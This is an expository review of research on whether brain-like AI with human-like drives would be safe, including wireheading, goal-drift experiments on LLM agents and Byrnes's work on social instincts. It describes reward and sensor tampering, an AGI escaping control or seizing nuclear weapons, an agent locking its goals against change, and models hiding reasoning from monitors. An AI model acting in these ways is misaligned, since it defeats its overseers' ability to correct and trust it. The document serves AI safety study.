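In representation hacking, the agent keeps its wants but changes the evidence that they have been met. An agent that values cute, fluffy rabbits might find it easier to simulate them than to maintain the fields and burrows that real ones need. If its wants spread by association, they will probably spread to the simulation, because it can resemble real rabbits in almost every respect.

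The authors offer the popularity of video games as weak evidence that people are drawn to this. It is weak because players know they are playing, so games show that simulated success can be rewarding, but not that people will accept it in place of the real thing. The authors also cite Buddhism, which encourages people to reinterpret what happens to them, but they concede that it probably involves changing one's wants as well.

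Judging by present goals does not solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its interface that would let it rewrite its own utility function. Their theorem implies that a program with the right kind of foresight would leave the function alone, but the theorem does not rule out the program tampering with the chessboard software so that lost games look like wins.

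A companion paper, Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), deals with that case. Its agent treats reward as evidence about what its designers value, and may not take any action that it expects to shift its beliefs about their values in a particular direction. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the designers would approve of a result, and it produces that result and waits for an honest verdict, its belief is equally likely to rise to 100 per cent or fall to 0, so the average is still 50. If it rigs the sensor to report approval, its belief is certain to rise to 100, so the rule forbids the action. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether you have any, but deciding to look should not, and holding up a photograph of milk would be cheating in the same way as rigging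 the sensor.

Herd and colleagues describe the rule more broadly, as a ban on any action that should produce an expected change in the agent's world model. They thought it might work but worried that its complexity would add risk. The agent also needs reasonable starting beliefs about what its designers might value, and Everitt and Hutter had no robust way to supply them. The chapter's alternative is to define each goal so carefully that no simulation could satisfy it. That would be hard, but Herd and colleagues point out that anyone who hard-wires goals already has to define them with great care.

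### The dilemma

Each remedy makes some other problem worse:

| | Wants that spread by association, as in humans | Hard-wired goals |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Likely | Eliminated |
| Representation drift | Much reduced | Possibly catastrophic |
| Both kinds of hacking | Likely | Reduced, if the agent also predicts and scores outcomes |
| Practical cost | Efficient, with the brain as a guide | Slow to run, and very hard to specify |

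Herd and colleagues do not claim to know whether AI modelled on the brain is safer than other designs. They suspect that commercial pressure may decide which kind gets built, since the brain is the only working example of general intelligence and a design based on it may be ready much sooner.

The table describes two extremes, and an engineer could look for something in between. For instance, a system might acquire new wants freely during a supervised upbringing and much more slowly afterwards. The chapter calls for specific proposals of this sort and says that the differences between them are likely to matter.

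### Would a powerful human stay kind?

The left-hand column is attractive only if human motivation is worth copying. The authors base this on their premise that most people would use great power well, including by preventing nuclear war and engineered plagues.

This is compatible with their own remark that people collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. Feeding a neighbour takes a stamp collector time and money, but it would take almost nothing from someone with unlimited capacity. Even mild goodwill might then be enough for that person to end hunger, but it might not be enough to make them give up control, tolerate disagreement or give the people they fed a say in how they lived.

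"Most" is also a weak guarantee for a system that may be built only once. If nine people in ten would use such power well (an invented figure), an AGI with the motives of a randomly chosen person would have a one in ten chance of using it badly. Its designers could try to copy an unusually kind person, but they would need to know what made that person kind.

The chapter's account of how freely human motives change raises a further doubt about the premise, which concerns what people would do with their present motives. Power would change what a person learned from. Other people's anger and approval help to keep most of us considerate, and someone whom nobody dared to criticise would get much less honest anger or approval. A benevolent person might therefore gradually become less kind, or might accept the implant. The case for the brain-like design would need to show that human kindness is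 common and that it lasts under those conditions.

### Experiments on AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have been measuring "goal drift" in agents built on large language models. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment portfolio. The written instructions gave each model one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each model then came under pressure from news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order it to switch.

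The score was the fall in the share of the budget that the agent put into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2. Each run covered 30 simulated quarters and had 20 versions. Models told simply to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More forceful instructions reduced the drift considerably.

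Another test is closer to what the chapter describes. The researchers told the agents to pursue profit first, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then to switch back. The longer an agent had pursued profit, the more it tended to continue. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it was sometimes slow to sell the old ones.

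*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters under pressure alone. The researchers then had each model take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and showed it the record of GPT-4o mini's decisions. After this, several of the newer models drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

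Neither experiment directly measures any of the chapter's four changes. The goals came from written instructions, and the models' networks did not change during a run, so no lasting desire could form. The nearest match is motivation drift, since a temporary aim took over from the main one. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift this way, with the example of a checking agent that focuses so heavily on catching errors that it rejects correct answers.

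But the cause seems to be different. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agents' past replies with random strings, the agents drifted more as the number of such replies grew, apparently because they were copying the pattern. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, as most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, the agents were behaving more like the rat that keeps pressing a lever when it is full than like a person who has come to love money. To test motivation drift directly, researchers would have to reward an agent over a long period of training, then remove the reward and see what it still pursued. Herd's planned simulations would have been a step toward such a test.

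## From 2019 to 2026: do human-like drives make AI safe?

Two of the four authors have since returned to the 2017 argument, and they disagree about it. Jilk still wants engineers to build AGI that resembles a human as closely as possible. Herd accepts much of the reasoning but no longer concludes that such a system would be safe.

### Jilk and Herd part company

Jilk, in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an entry in the philanthropic Future Fund's competition for essays on AI, began with other dangers. Martin Hellman has estimated the chance of nuclear war at 1 per cent a year. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, that adds up to about 54 per cent:

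**1 − 0.99⁷⁸ ≈ 0.54**

The Future Fund's figures implied a 9 per cent chance of an AGI catastrophe by 2100. Jilk doubts that governments will ever control such threats, and concludes that perhaps only an AGI whose goals fit human interests can.

This AGI would have to be human-like throughout, not just in its perception, and people would have to raise it much like a child. Jilk calls this a "devil you know" strategy, given that proofs of safety are out of reach. The AGI would then take control of nuclear weapons and, to some extent, of human institutions. Jilk accepts that nobody could know its goals in advance, but hopes it would want to preserve humanity much as some people want to protect animals.

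The two percentages measure different things. A nuclear war might not end humanity, and the 9 per cent covers AGI of every kind, while Jilk gives no estimate for the human-like kind. The AGI also could not prevent a war that began before it was built. If building it took forty years, Hellman's figure implies a 33 per cent chance of nuclear war in that time.

One reader of the essay objected that small errors could matter a great deal, because an AI might come very close to a human mind and still resemble a deeply paranoid one. Once such an AGI had taken charge, nobody could dismiss it the way a laboratory can dismiss a paranoid colleague.

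Jilk notes in the essay that Herd disagrees on numerous points. Herd explained some of them in a 2025 post, *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*. Herd still endorses much of the 2017 paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions". Herd had only half endorsed those conclusions at the time, as a compromise with the other authors. Nothing shows how far Read shared the paper's optimism.

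In the discussion under the post, Herd argued that the 2017 approach was inadequate for two reasons. An AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because these are hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it did have them, humans are not reliably good outside the societies that keep them in check.

Herd's example for the second reason was genocide. Some instigators may lack a conscience, but many participants have ordinary social instincts. They persuade themselves that the victims deserve it, or they keep quiet because they fear for their families. A reader replied that a language model has no peer group to pressure it. Lacking a peer group would remove one cause of cruelty, but also one of the main restraints on it. *Alignment is social*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the general point that every human society must find ways to get self-interested people to act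 for the good of others.

Herd still compares AI with humans, but now mostly as a warning. Humans pursue goals, deceive one another and are sometimes dangerous, and researchers worry that AGI will be the same. Herd thinks people who saw AI as human-like would rightly be more alarmed by it, provided they remembered that it lacked the instincts that make most people kind. Herd therefore weakly favours faster progress on human-like assistants while their abilities are still limited. A reader pointed out that some people have already fallen in love with chatbots, so seeing AI as human-like might make people less alarmed.

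Herd also discussed whether goals stay stable in an earlier post, which described humans as stable in the short term because people who lose their religion usually go on helping others, an example also found in the 2018 chapter. A reader objected that a bad night's sleep can be enough to stop someone wanting to help. Herd answered that many such changes affect only lesser goals, while the central goal of being happy stays the same. But if being happy is a person's one fixed goal, they have every reason to accept the chapter's bliss implant.

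Read does not appear to have published anything on AI safety since the 2018 chapter. Read's laboratory, the SANDLAB, studies motivation, personality, depression, anxiety and coherence-based reasoning, in which people adjust their views of the evidence until everything fits together. Read and Dan Simon have argued that this process underlies a wide range of reasoning biases.

### Learning and steering

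The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave the question its fullest later treatment in a series of posts on brain-like AGI, published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. Byrnes considers the 2017 paper generally reasonable and agrees with its claim that engineers would first have to work out how human social instincts operate, but expects that, by default, nobody will do so in time.

The argument starts from a division of the brain that Byrnes describes in *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series. More than 90 per cent of the human brain, including the cortex, belongs to what Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem. Its output starts out more or less random and becomes useful only through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits are innate, shaped by evolution, and they send the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.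 Squirrels and humans may have broadly similar learning machinery, but their steering circuits reward squirrels for burying nuts and humans for social standing.

The division helps explain why social instincts are so hard to copy. Mice have a built-in circuit that makes them run when a dark shape expands overhead, since it may be a bird. That circuit cannot rely on the visual cortex. The cortex learns from scratch, so genes cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will represent birds. The steering part therefore has its own simple visual system.

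Simple built-in detectors can pick out a dark shape or a face. Sympathy is more difficult because it has to respond to facts such as "my friend has just lost her job", which the brain represents only as learned patterns in the cortex. A built-in circuit must therefore react to a pattern it cannot identify directly. Byrnes has sketched how the brain might do this, but engineers would need a version precise enough to write as code.

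Not everyone accepts the division. In a 2026 summary of the revisions, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes lists O'Reilly among those who think the cortex learns from scratch, but evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker hold that much of its knowledge is innate. If the psychologists are right, engineers might find it harder to copy human learning without also copying some human motives.

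### Which drives does intelligence need?

Byrnes sorts the possible drives of a brain-like AGI into three groups:

| Kind of drive | Examples | Will builders include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; perhaps attention to people and language | Yes, or the system will not work |
| Human, but not needed for intelligence | Kindness to friends, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger | Only if they learn how it works and choose to add it |
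| Found in no animal | Raising a company's bank balance | Yes, because it is easy and useful at first |

Curiosity matters most when a system starts learning. A system that knows nothing cannot tell which information will be useful, so it needs some reward for finding things out. Later it can seek information as a means to its other goals, and engineers could probably switch the curiosity drive off. But curiosity alone might leave a system studying patterns in clouds forever, so Byrnes suspects that it would also need a drive to attend to people and speech.

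This concedes part of the 2017 paper's claim that social drives may be essential for intelligence. Both sides cite evidence that newborn babies turn towards faces. But engineers could get this benefit just by rewarding the system for attending to human speech, which existing software can detect.

Byrnes's main evidence that general intelligence doesn't require kindness is that high-functioning sociopaths exist. They understand science, make elaborate plans and can answer ethics questions correctly, but ethics does not motivate them. He adds that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a patient without an amygdala all have general intelligence, though their social instincts differ widely.

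These cases show convincingly that an intelligent mind can do without kindness. Byrnes also thinks it likely that such a mind can do without social drives altogether, but the cases do not establish this, because each group differs in some instincts and keeps others. Sociopaths, as Byrnes acknowledges, find people more interesting to manipulate than toys. A child with no interest in people would be a better test. The narrower result is still enough to matter for safety, because builders who only need a system to pay attention to people can leave out concern for them.

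Byrnes expects builders to take the quickest route to AGI, which is to copy human learning, add the few drives it needs and then reward whatever they want done. An AI rewarded for a rising bank balance would at first earn money in ordinary ways. Once it was clever enough, it might hack the bank instead, or try to escape control so that nobody could stop it.

### What an upbringing can do

Byrnes agrees with the 2017 paper that a loving home would not be enough without social drives, and quotes Yudkowsky's point that someone would have to build the machinery that makes children respond to kindness with kindness.

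Byrnes thinks a loving upbringing would probably work for a brain-like AGI with the right drives, but he sees two problems with relying on it. One is that the AGI would keep learning after its upbringing ended. Children often behave as their parents wish while living with them, then adopt different habits after moving to a distant city. An AGI might do the same, unless it rewrote itself to preserve its early values.

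The other problem is speed. If computers could run a brain-like system a thousand times faster than a brain, it could live through twenty years of experience in about a week. But if its upbringing also required, say, 5,000 hours of conversation with people, that would take about thirty weeks, even if it talked day and night. A rival developer that skipped the conversations could train many versions in that time.

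Byrnes suggests that an AGI might learn mostly by watching videos of people, which engineers can speed up. Engineers could also mark which people it should admire, which parents cannot do for their children. The AGI would still learn socially, but without much of the close personal contact that made the comparison with child-rearing attractive.

### Sympathy, approval and power

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers what would happen if engineers managed to copy the relevant instincts. The two most important are "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you. Byrnes would leave out the corresponding drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

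Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very powerful agent. The agent might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin because that would make them feel good. It would have understood its goal correctly, unlike the agent in the 2018 chapter's heroin example. In humans, the desire for approval counteracts this danger. Over time, it leads people to take pride in being honest and in respecting other people's choices.

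Byrnes argues that some balance between sympathy and pride should work. Very strong sympathy would make the agent force bliss on everyone and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so there should be a useful range in between. But the range may depend on how many people the agent can affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gains 0.01 points of sympathy for each person it forces bliss on, and loses 50 points of pride in total. With 100 people it gains only 1 point, so it refuses. With a million people it gains 10,000, so it goes ahead. Engineers would have to limit how sympathy adds up across people, or make the loss of pride grow with the number of people wronged.

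Power could weaken the influence of approval in another way, which is Herd's second reason applied to a machine. Byrnes describes feeling tempted to say something dishonest and immediately picturing the shame of being caught. An AGI far more intelligent than its observers might be sure that nobody would catch it, or might even alter people's minds so that they admired it.

Byrnes argues both sides and ends up thinking that some human motives would survive. People sometimes stand by their principles when everyone around them disapproves, and some try to live up to a fictional character who cannot reward or punish them. Byrnes concludes that this kind of integrity can exist without a balance of power but does not arise automatically. Engineers would have to know what produces it, which is harder than copying an average person.

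### Settling for human standards

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, thinks people should lower their expectations of alignment. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai proposes that an agent's behaviour should almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as we expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. To deal with unexpected situations, even a robot waiter would need autonomy, imagination and the ability to keep learning. These abilities would also let it deceive and disobey, so Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible for any truly useful AGI.

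Minai's proposals have much in common with the 2017 paper. Minai argues that engineers should make AGI more like an animal in its design and drives, so that it and humans can understand each other. They should also teach it values in stages from the start, as children learn them. Minai compares the usual practice of training a powerful model first and correcting its behaviour afterwards to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

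A standard that works for people may be too low for machines. Suppose that one decision in a million is seriously unacceptable, and that an agent makes a thousand decisions a day (both figures are invented). One agent would make an unacceptable decision about every three years, which a society could cope with. A million copies would make a thousand a day, and if they shared a flaw, they might all make one at once. Minai says that humans may be no more able to constrain such agents than chimpanzees are to constrain us.

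Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers, have proposed copying the brain more selectively. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* assesses eight ways brain research might help, from simulating whole brains to borrowing neuroscientists' methods for interpreting brain activity. The proposal closest to the 2017 paper is to work out the brain's reward functions. Researchers might infer them from behaviour, compare related species, or train networks on various tasks and see which networks come to resemble the brain.

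Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans wage war and favour their own groups, and that a simple copy of the brain would reproduce these faults. Copying an exceptionally good person would not guarantee good behaviour, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. Mineault and colleagues recommend copying only particular strengths, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. This does not assume that most people would use great power well, but it requires separating good traits from bad ones. Byrnes thinks compassion can probably be separated from the enjoyment of an enemy's suffering, but warns that other pairs of traits may not be separable.

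Minai praises the roadmap but finds its methods ambitious. Simulating a fruit fly in detail is becoming feasible, but simulating a human, or even a rodent, would be extremely difficult.

Copying human motives may also be unnecessary. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. On this view, humans show one way a mind can be decent, and engineers can look for others.

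### Language models

Large language models are different because they learn from human writing but have no counterpart to the brain's steering circuits. Byrnes thinks their abilities come mostly from an unusual kind of imitation. A model that has learned to predict what a person would write next writes it automatically, whereas people copy what they see others do only if they have some reason to. Byrnes accepts that this may help language models follow instructions sensibly, but he does not expect brain-like AGI to share the benefit.

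The 2017 argument therefore does not cover these models directly, since they can produce human-like behaviour without working as humans do. The comparison with humans should be most reliable in situations that people have often written about, and least reliable in situations no human has ever been in, such as controlling the world. Even on an ordinary office task in the goal-drift experiments, models that had all learned from human writing responded very differently to the same pressure, and an observer could not have predicted from human psychology which of them would keep to their goals.

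Herd thinks that agents built on language models are becoming more human-like in some respects, as developers give them memory and train them with reinforcement learning on long tasks. In September 2025 he described an imaginary agent of this kind, "SuperClaude", which is helpful and well behaved when its makers release it. When a user asks it to assess a product, it sorts the customer reviews, then checks why it was sorting them. It was doing so to assess the product, because the user had asked it to. It may then ask why it does what users ask, and its makers have given it no clear answer.

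From there it could reach many conclusions. It might decide that it really does want to help, or that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe. Once it saw that its goals competed for time and resources, it would also have a reason to protect the most important ones from change. Herd once hoped this would preserve an agent's original good goals, but now expects the agent to examine its goals first and then lock in whatever conclusion it reaches.

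Training might not prevent this. When a model abandons its task during training, it loses reward and becomes less likely to do so again. Once it stops abandoning the task, training no longer strengthens its resistance, so it ends up with barely enough for the situations it has met. Herd compares the model with a child. A kind ten-year-old usually grows into a kind adult, partly because the brain keeps rewarding sympathy and company while the child's ideas change, but a language model has nothing similar to keep it stable.

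These arguments concern a hypothetical system, and Herd had found no experiment that tested them directly. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which examined whether models moved sensibly between a small goal and the larger goal it served.

Unlike a brain, many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a second model can read it and step in. The check in the 2018 chapter covered only actions. Herd thinks reading the reasoning could delay dangerous conclusions but probably not prevent them permanently, because a capable model might learn to leave its real reasoning out of the text.
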